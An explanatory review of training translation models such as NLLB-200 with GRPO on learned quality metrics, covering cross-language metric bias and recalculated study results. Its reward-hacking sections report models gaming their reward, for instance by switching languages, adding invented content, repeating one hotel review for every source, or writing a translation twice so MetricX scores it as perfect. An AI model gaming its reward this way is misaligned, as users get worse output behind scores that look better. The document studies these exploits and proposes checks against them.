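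chrF should give a Serbian translation in Latin letters a score close to zero, because it shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Since chrF only reached 17% for Serbian, most of the catastrophic translations probably weren't in the wrong script. The raters may have accepted many translations in Latin letters and given most of their lowest scores for other faults.

Training depends on the reward scoring a catastrophic candidate below an acceptable one for the same source. If the reward prefers the wrong dialect, a single correct candidate could get a negative advantage, and training would make it less probable. If all twelve candidates are in the wrong dialect, training can only improve the translation within that dialect.

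In the NLLB study, this risk is greatest for Traditional Chinese, because NLLB-200 often confuses it with Simplified Chinese and mixes the two scripts. Neither LaBSE nor COMET-Kiwi takes the requested script as an input. A short program could check each candidate for characters that occur only in the wrong script and lower the reward if it finds any. Detecting the wrong dialect of Arabic would be harder, because the dialects share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary.

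### Equal quality in nine languages

Another question is whether a metric uses the same scale in every language. To test this, researchers need translations of equal quality in several languages, and separate groups of human raters can't easily provide them because one group may be stricter than another. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, constructed such translations instead:

1. They took 102 English sentences from FLORES with human translations into Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Lao, Sinhala, Spanish and Vietnamese.
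2. GPT-4o inserted one major error into each translation. It added information, left something out, changed the meaning, or put a phrase back into English. It did this separately for each half of the sentence, which gave up to eight damaged versions.
3. Native speakers rejected versions in which the error did not change the meaning or the rest of the sentence had also changed. Six languages had two reviewers each, and Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had one.
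4. The researchers then combined up to five errors in one translation, as long as the errors did not overlap.

MQM deducts 15 points from a translation with three major errors, whether it is in Lao or German. This assumes that a major error is equally serious in every language, which is only roughly true. The errors are also artificial, although *XQ-MEval* reports similar differences between languages in real MQM ratings for English-to-German and English-to-Russian translation.

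Liu and colleagues measured the bias with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of a metric's average scores for the nine languages divided by the mean of those scores. An unbiased metric would have a coefficient of 0%.

| Metric | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-Kiwi (2022) | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| COMET-22 | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| COMET-Kiwi (2023) | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| chrF++ | 7.6% | 16.2% |
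| MetricX-23, reference-free | 23.6% | 15.4% |

The 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi is the most consistent metric in this table, but its average score for a translation with one error still varies, from 0.804 in Sinhala to 0.745 in Lao. Its scores also fall faster in Sinhala, by 0.242 between one error and five, compared with 0.166 in Lao. The study did not include LaBSE among its nine metrics, and it shares only Japanese and Chinese with the NLLB study. COMET-Kiwi's average score falls by 0.217 between one error and five in both Chinese and German, so it doesn't seem especially insensitive to errors in Chinese. This fits the suspicion that something about the graded test lowered its result for Chinese.

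### When the bias cancels

Most of this bias cancels within a GRPO group. To see how much is left, we can treat COMET-Kiwi's average scores in *XQ-MEval* as the rewards for a group of four candidates with one to four errors:

| Errors | Sinhala score | Sinhala advantage | Lao score | Lao advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.804 | +1.42 | 0.745 | +1.46 |
| 2 | 0.727 | +0.38 | 0.682 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 0.656 | −0.57 | 0.638 | −0.53 |
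| 4 | 0.607 | −1.23 | 0.601 | −1.22 |

The advantages for Sinhala and Lao are nearly the same. Without the division by the standard deviation, updates for Sinhala would be about 1.4 times as large as those for Lao.

The averages in the table contain very little noise, but scores for single translations contain much more. This noise is more likely to put two translations in the wrong order when a metric's scores fall more slowly as errors are added. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. COMET-Kiwi would then score a translation with one error below a translation with two errors about 18% of the time in Sinhala and 23% in Lao, and GRPO's normalisation can't correct these misrankings.

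The hybrid reward averages COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE scores. COMET-Kiwi's scores span a range about 30% narrower in Lao than in Sinhala, so they would influence the average less in Lao unless LaBSE's range narrowed too.

The bias can also change the ranking of candidates if it depends on the type of error. For example, a metric might penalise leftover English heavily in Japanese, where Latin letters stand out, but only lightly in German. A German candidate with an untranslated phrase could then score higher than one with a less serious error. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether metrics respond to error types differently across languages.

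One proposed correction for the bias is to rescale each language's scores to the same mean and standard deviation. This helps when comparing systems by a metric averaged over many languages, where the bias doesn't cancel. But for the 2022 COMET-Kiwi, rescaling only raised the rank correlation with the constructed quality levels from 0.44 to 0.45 for individual translations across all nine languages. Most of COMET-Kiwi's disagreement with those levels therefore has little to do with differences in scale between languages, and GRPO's own normalisation can't remove it either.

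### Human ratings for African languages

Many languages have almost no human ratings of real translations. Li and colleagues collected more than 63,000 such ratings for 13 language pairs with an African target language, using news sentences and translations from up to six systems for most languages. One system was the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, so the Yoruba ratings include output from one of the models trained in the NLLB study.

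Two bilingual raters scored the same 300 translations in each language. Their agreement varied a great deal, and this limits how well any metric can appear to do. As in the earlier estimate for ESA, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between the two raters:

| Target language | Correlation between raters | Ceiling for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.757 | 0.87 |
| Yoruba | 0.567 | 0.75 |
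| Igbo | 0.314 | 0.56 |
| Zulu | 0.249 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.45 would be close to the ceiling for Zulu but poor for Twi. Translations into Zulu were generally good, and agreement tends to be lower when most translations deserve similar scores, so the low agreement on Zulu doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were careless. Li and colleagues left Igbo and Zulu out of their test set because of the low agreement.

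Even allowing for these limits, current metrics do badly on African languages. WMT25 included a test set of nearly 12,800 of these ratings in 11 language pairs, and Lavie and colleagues report that most metrics had rank correlations below 0.4. For Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlations were around 0.1. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest neural metric that teams submitted.

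Better metrics can be trained when human ratings are available. Li and colleagues used their ratings to train SSA-COMET, which uses a reference translation, and SSA-COMET-QE, which does not. They report that both metrics agree with human raters significantly better than AfriCOMET does, with especially large gains for Twi, Luo and Yoruba. SSA-COMET-QE needs only the source and the translation, so it could replace COMET-Kiwi in a reward for Yoruba without any other change to the training method. About 4,700 of its training examples are in Yoruba, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of ratings used to train COMET-Kiwi.

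For Tibetan, the simplest change would be to drop COMET-Kiwi and use LaBSE alone, which did slightly better than the hybrid on the graded test. That would remove a source of noise, but the reward would no longer draw on human quality ratings, so someone who reads Tibetan should first check how well LaBSE ranks samples from the policy.

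## Looking for ways the policy can exploit the reward

A metric can agree with human ratings on ordinary translations and still fail as a reward, because training pushes the policy towards translations that the metric overrates. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises this way but the translations do not improve.

A simple model shows how much of a gain in a metric's score can be error. Suppose the score is the true quality of a translation plus random error, and the two have equal variance. The metric then correlates with quality at about 0.71, which is higher than COMET-Kiwi's correlation in most comparisons with human ratings. If we pick the highest-scoring of 12 candidates, half of its lead over the average candidate comes from quality and half from error. In general, the share that comes from quality is the square of the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 it is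 only a quarter.

Rare metric errors that always favour the same fault are more dangerous than random ones. If one sample in 10,000 has a fault that the metric scores far too highly, a test on 1,000 translations would miss it about 90% of the time. A training run of 3,000 steps with 12 candidates each would sample 36,000 candidates and encounter the fault three or four times. When one candidate scores far above eleven similar ones, its advantage is about +3.3 and theirs are about −0.3, so each encounter makes the policy more likely to produce the fault again.

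He, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw errors spread in roughly this way in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. They trained NLLB-200 and the language model Llama 2, using older metrics related to COMET-Kiwi as the reward. Their method samples eight translations, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model to imitate it. Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were uncommon until late in training, when they surged, even though the reward rose throughout.

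### Additions and omissions

One of their examples is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. These are the scores that the metric gave to three English or German versions:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct English heading | 2.84 |
| The same heading plus five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone" | 5.60 |
| Correct German heading | 4.58 |

If these three were a GRPO group, the correct translation would get an advantage of −1.32 and the one with the invented rules +1.11.

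Newer metrics have similar weaknesses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO on MetricX-24, a Google metric that can score translations with or without a human reference. They used it without one, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). In one example, a Spanish translation of a sentence about drug-resistant tuberculosis adds that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and needs special medicines. Neither point is in the source, but MetricX gave the translation −3.11. The examples don't include scores for correct translations, so they show that adding content lowers the score only a little, but not that it earns a higher score than a faithful translation.

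Omissions are harder to spot because everything in the output can still be correct. If "The mayor, who took office in 2019, resigned" becomes "The mayor resigned", the sentence is still fluent and true, and its shorter length leaves less room for errors. The WMT26 programme on Machine Translate includes Maksim Silchenko's pre-registered audit of whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently.

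### The wrong language, or two at once

When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX, a multilingual language model, with MetricX as the only reward, the share of its output in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. MetricX cannot reliably identify which language the user asked for. For one French sentence that the model should have translated into German, an Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase scored −0.37, both close to perfect.

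A much smaller model learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation twice. MetricX receives all its inputs, including any reference, as one piece of text, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. The small model did this in 100% of its outputs, while the larger models never did.

NLLB-200 also makes wrong-language errors. He et al. trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version on four translation directions between English, Ukrainian and Czech, read the output, and found severe errors of this kind. The table gives the average results.

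| Training | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Reward alone | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| Reward with length and language checks | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET-22 rose while BLEURT fell by 18 points. The contrast was sharper for Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET-22 rose from 57.3 to 73.8 and BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1. COMET-22 did not detect the problem even with a human reference for comparison, probably because it has the same weakness as the reward.

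A defence against other exploits can cause mixed-language output. To discourage additions and omissions, Liu and colleagues reward translations whose words match up with those in the source. An untranslated word matches itself perfectly, so a German sentence that keeps the English words "empowered environment" gets full credit for both. An ordinary language identifier often misses such mixing because most of the sentence is German.

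### Fluent text that is unfaithful to the source

The most extreme case predates GRPO. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on several reference-based metrics, one at a time, to see what behaviour each would produce. With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model began to translate unrelated sentences as the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a".

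Two near-identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the model's 3,003 test translations. BLEURT had risen by 15%, while BLEU had fallen to zero. Training on another metric, BARTScore, for translation in the opposite direction produced long strings of "Mallorca!".

Yan and colleagues traced the review to the model's original training data, which contained many hotel reviews. An exploit requires a metric that overrates a text and a policy that is likely to produce it, and the hotel reviews in the training data made this text likely. A metric can therefore look safe with one policy and fail with another. BLEURT caused no such collapse in the three directions into English, where scores on the other learned COMET-style metrics rose along with BLEURT scores.

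### Removing WALAR's checks

Liu and colleagues call their repaired reward WALAR. It has three parts:

1. A language identifier examines the translation. If the language is wrong, the reward is −25, whatever MetricX gives.
2. A second tool masks any passages in another language, so copied words can't earn credit.
3. A word aligner matches the source words with the remaining words of the translation, and the reward is the MetricX score plus 20 times the alignment score.

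The alignment score is an F1, `2PR / (P + R)`, where P is the share of the translation's words that have a match in the source and R is the share of source words that have a match in the translation. A ten-word translation of a ten-word source scores 1 if every word matches. Adding ten invented words halves P, and dropping half of the translation halves R. Either change lowers the F1 to 0.67, which reduces the reward by 6.7 points. MetricX would have to overrate the faulty translation by more than that for the policy to gain reward.

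The researchers trained LLaMAX on the full reward and on two reduced versions. They measured the results with spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts word fragments, and with xCOMET, a learned metric. They ran xCOMET with reference translations and gave any output in the wrong language the lowest xCOMET score. The scores below are for translation out of seven representative languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | spBLEU | xCOMET |
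|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The language check fixes the most obvious failure. But if the reward leaves out word alignment, spBLEU ends up below its starting point even though xCOMET rises by five points. On xCOMET alone, this reduced reward would look slightly better than the full one.

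Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to additions. The output lengths only partly support this. Output averaged 79 tokens with the language check alone and 65 with the full reward, compared with 62 for the references, but the untrained model's output averaged 83 and had a better spBLEU. Something besides length must have deteriorated, and someone would have to read the translations to find out what.

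None of the experiments removed only the language check, so we don't know how a reward with just MetricX and word alignment would behave. Since words copied from the source align well with it, that reward might lead to even more untranslated text than MetricX alone.

The weight on word alignment matters too. On a validation set, raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but at 25 spBLEU fell to 16.7 and xCOMET also dropped. The policy can also exploit a check that is part of the reward, and too much weight on it may do more harm than good. A weight of 5 achieved most of the spBLEU improvement, at 18.3, and the best xCOMET score of the six settings.

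The fixed penalty of −25 can also make GRPO less sensitive to differences between acceptable translations. If one of eight candidates is in the wrong language and the other seven have rewards around +9, the outlier raises the group's standard deviation to about 11. A one-point difference in reward between two acceptable translations then becomes a difference of only 0.09 in advantage. The policy learns to avoid the wrong language but learns almost nothing else from that group. The method used by He and colleagues doesn't have this problem because it discards every candidate except the best.

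### Retraining the reward against the policy

Checks like these only catch faults that someone has anticipated. Another approach is to update the reward as the policy changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RIVAL* on Chinese-to-English subtitles at the video company Bilibili.

The first reward model was trained to tell translations by GPT-4o from those by Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker model to be improved. It was right 99.5% of the time. But when GRPO used it as the reward, the policy learned to add content that wasn't in the source, and it ended up worse than a model trained simply to imitate GPT-4o. Output length wasn't obviously abnormal, so a length check would have missed the problem.

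The 99.5% accuracy was measured on translations by the original Qwen model. As the policy changed, it produced translations unlike any that the reward model had been trained or tested on. Even a near-perfect test score before training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will judge translations accurately later in the run. The graded quality test in the NLLB study has the same limitation, because it doesn't use samples from the policy.

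*RIVAL* then had the updated policy translate new examples, and retrained the reward model to distinguish its translations from GPT-4o's. The retraining data included some older examples so that the reward model could still detect earlier faults. GPT-4o rated the results on accuracy, completeness, coherence and style.

| Model | Average GPT-4o rating | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 3.13 | 64.0 |
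| Imitation of GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.5 |

The first round of retraining helped a lot, but GPT-4o's ratings fell after the second. The COMET-Kiwi score didn't reflect this decline and rose by 0.2 points, too little to mean much. However, GPT-4o wrote the translations that the policy was learning to match, so it may rate output that resembles its own more highly.

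Li and colleagues suggest that a reward based only on preferences lets the policy explore too much. On news translation, they had the reward model predict BLEU as well, which ties the reward more closely to the wording of a reference translation. For English to Chinese, the preference reward alone lowered BLEU from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds, while the combined reward raised it from 34.8 to 39.4. COMET-Kiwi rose in both cases. They didn't report results for the combined reward on subtitles, where the problem had appeared.

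### A reward that suppresses a dialect

A reward can also push the policy towards the standard variety of a language when the user wants a regional one. In *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrero Castelló (2026) adapted Google's TranslateGemma to Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken in the Valencian Community. The model has only one language code for all of Catalan and writes the eastern standard by default.

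Guerrero Castelló first trained the model on 50,000 Spanish–Valencian sentence pairs, then applied GRPO with one of two rewards. The *classifier reward* combined chrF with a program's estimate of whether a human wrote the translation. The *composite reward* combined chrF, COMET and a measure of vocabulary variety, with a penalty for copying the Spanish. Guerrero Castelló measured dialect by counting how often the output used the Valencian form in 35 pairs of contrasting words, such as *seua* instead of *seva* ("his" or "her").

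| Model | chrF | Valencian forms |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 69.0 | 3.2% |
| After training on sentence pairs | 83.2 | 41.0% |
| Then GRPO with the classifier reward | 81.7 | 15.9% |
| Then GRPO with the composite reward | 84.7 | 36.2% |

The classifier reward made both quality and dialect worse. With the composite reward, the model scored higher on all five quality metrics but used fewer Valencian forms than before GRPO.

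The classifier probably failed because it was trained only on standard Catalan, so it probably scores *seua* as a mistake. The model used *seua* 100% of the time before GRPO and 45% afterwards, and it stopped using the Valencian words for "today", "small" and "see". This happened within 80 training steps, and the classifier never supplied more than 30% of the reward.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because training with the composite reward used twice as many sentences and more steps. But that can't explain why the classifier reward undid what the model had already learned. The decline under the composite reward is more surprising, since its chrF component compares the output with Valencian references and should favour Valencian forms. A single changed letter has little effect on chrF, which may explain the decline.

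The hybrid reward takes no account of the requested dialect, so only the policy's own habits would keep a regional variety in place.

### When every candidate scores alike

Training can also collapse without any exploit when all 12 candidates score nearly the same, because GRPO magnifies the tiny differences between their scores. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues call this *reward variance collapse* and use it to explain their worst results.

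The Tibetan runs of 10,000 steps did well at first. The smaller model peaked at 2.47 chrF++ above its baseline of 23.37, and the larger one at 0.68 above its baseline of 26.45. Without early stopping, both ended below 2.0 chrF++, so their output had almost nothing in common with the references.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say the cause is small reward differences that become large updates. The updates are large only relative to those differences. In a group of 12, no advantage can exceed about 3.3, however close together the rewards are. A collapsed group therefore changes the policy about as much as a healthy one, but in a direction that is mostly noise. Many such updates in a row can ruin a model that was translating well.

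The constant ε offers little protection. When the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.001, it reduces the advantages by only 9%. The researchers conclude that ε was sufficient for runs of 3,000 steps and failed at 10,000, but one of their own results contradicts this. When they trained on Spanish-to-Yoruba translation with the shorter schedule, the final model was 3.43 chrF++ below the baseline, which they attribute to the same kind of collapse. The best saved copy from that run was 0.11 above the baseline.

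Reward hacking may also have caused some of the damage in Tibetan. COMET-Kiwi's scores for Tibetan are close to random, so the policy could have drifted towards nonsense that happens to score well. The average reward would help to separate the two explanations, because it keeps rising in reward hacking but levels off or falls when the policy is following noise. The paper doesn't report the average reward for the collapsed runs.

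The two failures can also occur together. A policy that has found an output like the hotel review will produce it for every candidate, so the rewards in the group will be almost identical.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model might prevent a collapse. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found that the strength of this penalty made little difference, but they tested it only on Basque and Traditional Chinese and compared only the best copy of the model from each run. Those tests can't show whether a stronger penalty would have protected the Tibetan runs after their best point.

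### Does LaBSE guard against unfaithful translations?

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues included LaBSE alongside COMET-Kiwi in their hybrid reward to guard against fluent but unfaithful translations. They never trained a policy on either metric alone, so their results don't show whether LaBSE provides that protection or whether COMET-Kiwi needed it.

The idea is plausible for some exploits. LaBSE should give a hotel review a low score when the source is about tuberculosis, and it was fairly good at detecting hallucinations in NLLB-200's output. When Yan and colleagues averaged BLEURT with either BERTScore, which compares the translation with the reference word by word, or an earlier version of COMET, the repeated sentences disappeared. But all three metrics used references, and averaging helps only if the metrics don't share the same weakness.

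LaBSE is much less convincing as a guard against omissions, which it detected less well than hallucinations. It also makes the reward easier to exploit with untranslated text. Both of its encoders use the same parameters, so an exact copy of the English source gets the same embedding as the source and a perfect score of 1. If a good translation scores 0.85 on LaBSE, the copy will get a higher hybrid reward unless COMET-Kiwi scores it at least 0.15 lower than the translation.

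The models in the NLLB study don't seem to have started copying English, at least not in the saved versions that the researchers evaluated. Their chrF++ scores rose, and copying would have lowered them sharply. Training on each language separately probably helped, because the policy had less reason to produce any other language.

The researchers suspect reward hacking in one case. After the larger model trained on Yoruba, chrF++ rose by 0.12 but COMET-22 fell by 0.006. If they are right, LaBSE failed to prevent reward hacking in the language where it did best on the graded test. But the evidence is thin, because a drop of 0.006 is well below the difference that people usually confirm, and the researchers did not call the smaller model's slightly larger drop on Belarusian (0.008) hacking.

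A proper test would be to train three policies for the same number of steps, one on each of the two metrics and one on their average, and have bilingual readers count the unfaithful translations. The smaller model needs only about 4 GB of graphics memory, so paying the readers would probably cost more than the training.

### Checks before and during training

Before training, a researcher can try the known exploits on the reward directly. For each of about 50 sentences, take a good translation and score it against these alternatives:

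- an exact copy of the source, and a paraphrase of it in the same language
- a good translation into a closely related language or dialect
- the good translation with an invented sentence added, with its last clause removed, or written out twice
- a common sentence in the target language that has nothing to do with the source

The good translation should always score higher than the alternatives. Any alternative that regularly beats it is an exploit the policy could find, and the researcher should add a check for it. Given a set of existing translations, researchers can create most of these alternatives without anyone who reads the target language.

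This won't reveal exploits that nobody has thought of. To look for those, the researcher can train a throwaway policy on the reward for longer than planned, with no safeguards, and read the highest-scoring outputs. Yan and colleagues found the hotel review in much this way, by training on the metric to test it.

During the real run, most failures leave a sign that a program can monitor:

| Failure | Sign |
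|---|---|
| Additions or repeated text | Output gets longer relative to the source |
| Omissions | Output gets shorter relative to the source |
| Wrong language | A language identifier flags more of the output |
| Mixed languages | More source words appear unchanged in the output |
| One text for every source | Fewer distinct translations across the test set |
| Loss of dialect | Words typical of the dialect become rarer |
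| Invented or unfaithful content | Reward rises while an unrelated metric falls; length and language may look normal |
| Collapse of reward variance | Rewards within each group bunch together, then quality drops suddenly |

Tracking the worst cases as well as the averages is useful because long and short outputs can cancel out in an average. He and colleagues warn that language identifiers are unreliable for languages with very little data, so a researcher who uses one to check the output language should first measure how often it rejects good human translations. A check for copied words can also wrongly flag ordinary names and loanwords.

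Early stopping is the simplest protection against late failures. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues evaluated the policy on 100 sentences every 50 steps and kept the best copy. If they chose it by chrF++, as their results suggest, the method needs at least 100 human translations in each target language, even though the reward needs none. Choosing the copy with the highest reward would offer no protection against reward hacking, because that copy may exploit the metric most.

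## Comparing the graded test with the gains from training

The graded quality test takes few resources to run, so it would be useful if it predicted how much a policy gains from training on a reward. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues think it partly does, because they find that gains tend to be largest where the untrained model is weakest and where discriminability (the strength of the correlation on the graded test) is highest. They trained policies for all 13 languages in the test, so we can check this claim against their results.

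### The training runs

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter, for each target language. In the main runs, they went through 997 English sentences from FLORES-200 three times, which took about 3,000 steps. They then measured chrF++ on 1,012 other FLORES-200 sentences.

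They also trained both models on 10,000 English news sentences for 10,000 steps. In a third experiment, they repeated the shorter schedule with Spanish source sentences, using only the smaller model and seven of the languages. All the gains below come from the best saved copy of the model in each run.

| Language | Baseline chrF++ (1.3B) | Discriminability | Gain, 1.3B | Gain, 600M | Gain, 1.3B on news |
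|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 14.5 | 0.885 | +5.03 | +3.94 | +4.88 |
| Basque | 49.9 | 0.947 | +2.57 | +2.44 | +2.57 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | 0.945 | +2.30 | +1.94 | +3.00 |
| Turkish | 56.1 | 0.940 | +1.80 | +0.91 | +1.69 |
| Tibetan | 26.5 | 0.872 | +1.33 | +3.01 | +0.68 |
| Czech | 55.2 | 0.955 | +1.29 | +0.50 | +1.80 |
| Bengali | 47.8 | 0.943 | +1.13 | +1.98 | +1.03 |
| Simplified Chinese | 21.8 | 0.887 | +1.12 | +1.73 | +1.15 |
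| Polish | 47.2 | 0.949 | +0.70 | +0.41 | +0.91 |
| Arabic | 54.4 | 0.964 | +0.68 | +0.08 | +0.43 |
| Japanese | 25.5 | 0.864 | +0.54 | +0.49 | +0.68 |
| Belarusian | 40.6 | 0.958 | +0.14 | +0.36 | +0.47 |
| Yoruba | 24.5 | 0.929 | +0.12 | +0.93 | −0.12 |

(The paper prints two sets of results for the smaller model without explaining the difference. Basque gains 2.44 from a baseline of 47.75 in one and 2.93 from 52.69 in the other. The table uses the first set, which the paper also uses for its comparison with Spanish.)

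### Recalculating the correlations

The paper's main examples are Traditional Chinese, Tibetan and Basque, but each fits only half of the claim. Traditional Chinese and Tibetan have weak baselines, but their discriminability is among the lowest in the study. Although the paper describes Tibetan's discriminability as above average, its appendix contradicts this. Basque has above-average discriminability, but its baseline is the fifth highest of the 13.

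A rank correlation tests the claim on all the languages at once. We rank the languages from lowest to highest on two measures, take the difference d between each language's two ranks, and calculate

`ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))`

Arabic, for example, ranks 13th on discriminability and 4th on gain at 1.3B, so its d is 9 and it adds 81 to the sum. Over all 13 languages the squared differences add up to 422, which gives

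`ρ = 1 − (6 × 422) / (13 × 168) = −0.16`

The paper doesn't report this correlation. If higher discriminability went with larger gains, it would be clearly positive.

For baseline and gain, the sum of squared rank differences is 264 and ρ is +0.27 (the paper has +0.28). The paper also reports that the correlation "strengthens" to +0.67 without Traditional Chinese, although its printed figures give a sum of 108 and a ρ of +0.62. All of these correlations are positive, which means that languages with stronger baselines gained more, the opposite of the claim. The researchers' checks on the +0.67 make this pattern look more solid. Resampling the data gave a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.98, and the correlation stayed significant when they left out any one of the remaining languages.

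The next table repeats the calculation for all four sets of runs from English. Every figure is recalculated from the study's printed results, and "TC" stands for Traditional Chinese.

| Runs | Baseline and gain | Without TC | Discriminability and gain | Without TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, FLORES-200 sentences | +0.27 | +0.62 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| 600M, FLORES-200 sentences | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.57 | −0.52 |
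| 1.3B, news sentences | +0.25 | +0.59 | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| 600M, news sentences | −0.02 | +0.25 | −0.44 | −0.36 |

If the claim holds, the correlations should be negative in the two baseline columns and positive in the two discriminability columns. The baseline correlation is weakly negative for the smaller model only. Any positive correlation for discriminability is negligible.

With 13 languages, a correlation must reach about 0.56 in either direction to be unlikely to be chance. Of the correlations that include Traditional Chinese, only the −0.57 does. The languages also differ in many other ways, so this correlation does not establish that worse rewards train better policies.

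The link between weak baselines and large gains therefore depends heavily on Traditional Chinese. The researchers treat it as a special case because NLLB-200 mixes the Traditional and Simplified scripts. That may well be true, but the source they cite doesn't establish it. The title in their reference list, *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, belongs to a 2023 paper by Burchell, Birch and colleagues, who found that language-identification programs confuse Traditional Chinese with written Yue (Cantonese). They didn't study NLLB-200's translations. If script mixing is the problem, counting Simplified characters in the output before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from fixing it.

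One other study has applied GRPO to NLLB-200. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had the model translate English into another language and back, and rewarded it for recovering the original English. Russian, which had the strongest baseline of their four languages, gained the most at both model sizes. The larger model's score rose from 50.10 to 55.16 on Russian and from 24.73 to 26.66 on Wolof. The sample is tiny and the reward is different, but these results also don't support the idea that weak baselines gain most.

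### A defence of the claim

Correlations over 13 languages are imprecise, and discriminability varies only from 0.864 to 0.964. Each value comes from 50 sentences, so some of the differences may be noise. Even if discriminability matters a lot, we might not see its effect across such a narrow range.

The baselines are also hard to compare across scripts. chrF++ relies on spaces to identify words, so in Chinese, Japanese and Tibetan the word matches nearly vanish, which lowers the score whatever the quality of the translation. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) uses plain chrF for Chinese, Khmer and Myanmar for this reason. Plain chrF only partly solves the problem, since a Chinese character carries far more meaning than a Latin letter. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) notes that chrF behaves much like BLEU for such scripts. The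 baselines of 14.5 in Traditional Chinese and 59.0 in Swahili therefore don't show how much better NLLB-200 is at Swahili.

We can partly avoid this problem by looking only at the nine languages that put spaces between words. For these languages, the correlation between baseline and gain is +0.75 at 1.3B and +0.13 at 600M, and the correlation between discriminability and gain is −0.15 at 1.3B and −0.68 at 600M. Nine languages are very few, and they still use four scripts, but the claim is no better supported on this subset.

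The researchers' defence is that high discriminability is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for large gains. This fits Arabic and Belarusian, which have the two highest discriminability scores but gain very little. But if high discriminability were necessary, languages with low scores wouldn't gain much. Traditional Chinese has the third-lowest score and the largest gain, and Tibetan has the second-lowest score and the second-largest gain at 600M.

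The defence is stronger if "necessary" refers to a minimum, perhaps somewhere below 0.86, that all 13 languages meet. Differences above that minimum might then matter very little. This is plausible, but these training runs can't test it because no language falls below the minimum.

### The repeat from Spanish

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues present the Spanish experiment as an independent replication of their pattern. The target languages gained in almost the same order as they had with English as the source language, with a rank correlation of 0.893.

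| Target language | Baseline from English | Gain from English | Baseline from Spanish | Gain from Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 13.90 | +3.94 | 10.43 | +4.05 |
| Tibetan | 23.37 | +3.01 | 22.24 | +2.71 |
| Basque | 47.75 | +2.44 | 44.63 | +0.94 |
| Bengali | 45.56 | +1.98 | 37.17 | +0.89 |
| Yoruba | 22.70 | +0.93 | 21.50 | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 52.68 | +0.91 | 42.50 | +0.82 |
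| Arabic | 51.12 | +0.08 | 39.42 | +0.12 |

The order of the gains is stable, at least for these seven languages, but that stability doesn't explain what causes the order. The correlation between the Spanish baselines and gains is only −0.21, and it becomes +0.26 without Traditional Chinese.

The table also allows a better test of whether weak baselines lead to large gains, because each row compares the same target language on the same test sentences, which removes the effect of different scripts. Baseline scores for translation from Spanish are 5.6 points lower on average, yet the average gain is 1.38 rather than 1.90, and five of the seven target languages gain less.

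The paper says the gain for Basque is smaller because Spanish and Basque are a more natural pair, which leaves less room for improvement. But the Spanish baseline for Basque is 3 points lower than the English one.

Arabic is even harder to explain this way. When the source is Spanish, its baseline is almost 12 points lower, yet it still gains only 0.12. The larger model also starts from a higher Arabic baseline than the smaller one and gains more. Both results count against a strong baseline, which had seemed the best of the researchers' three explanations for Arabic's small gain. However, the researchers didn't run the graded test on Spanish sources, and the reward may be less accurate for them, which could hide the benefit of a lower baseline.

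The researchers also trained the smaller model to imitate the human translations of the same FLORES-200 sentences. Ranked by their gains from three passes of this training, the 13 languages fall in nearly the same order as when ranked by their gains from GRPO, with a correlation of 0.92 (recalculated from the paper's comparison of the two methods). Imitation doesn't use a reward, so discriminability can't explain its order, and it probably doesn't explain most of the GRPO order either. A more likely explanation for the stable order is that some languages have more to gain from a small adapter, or that chrF++ rises more easily in them.

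### Accuracy and variance of a reward

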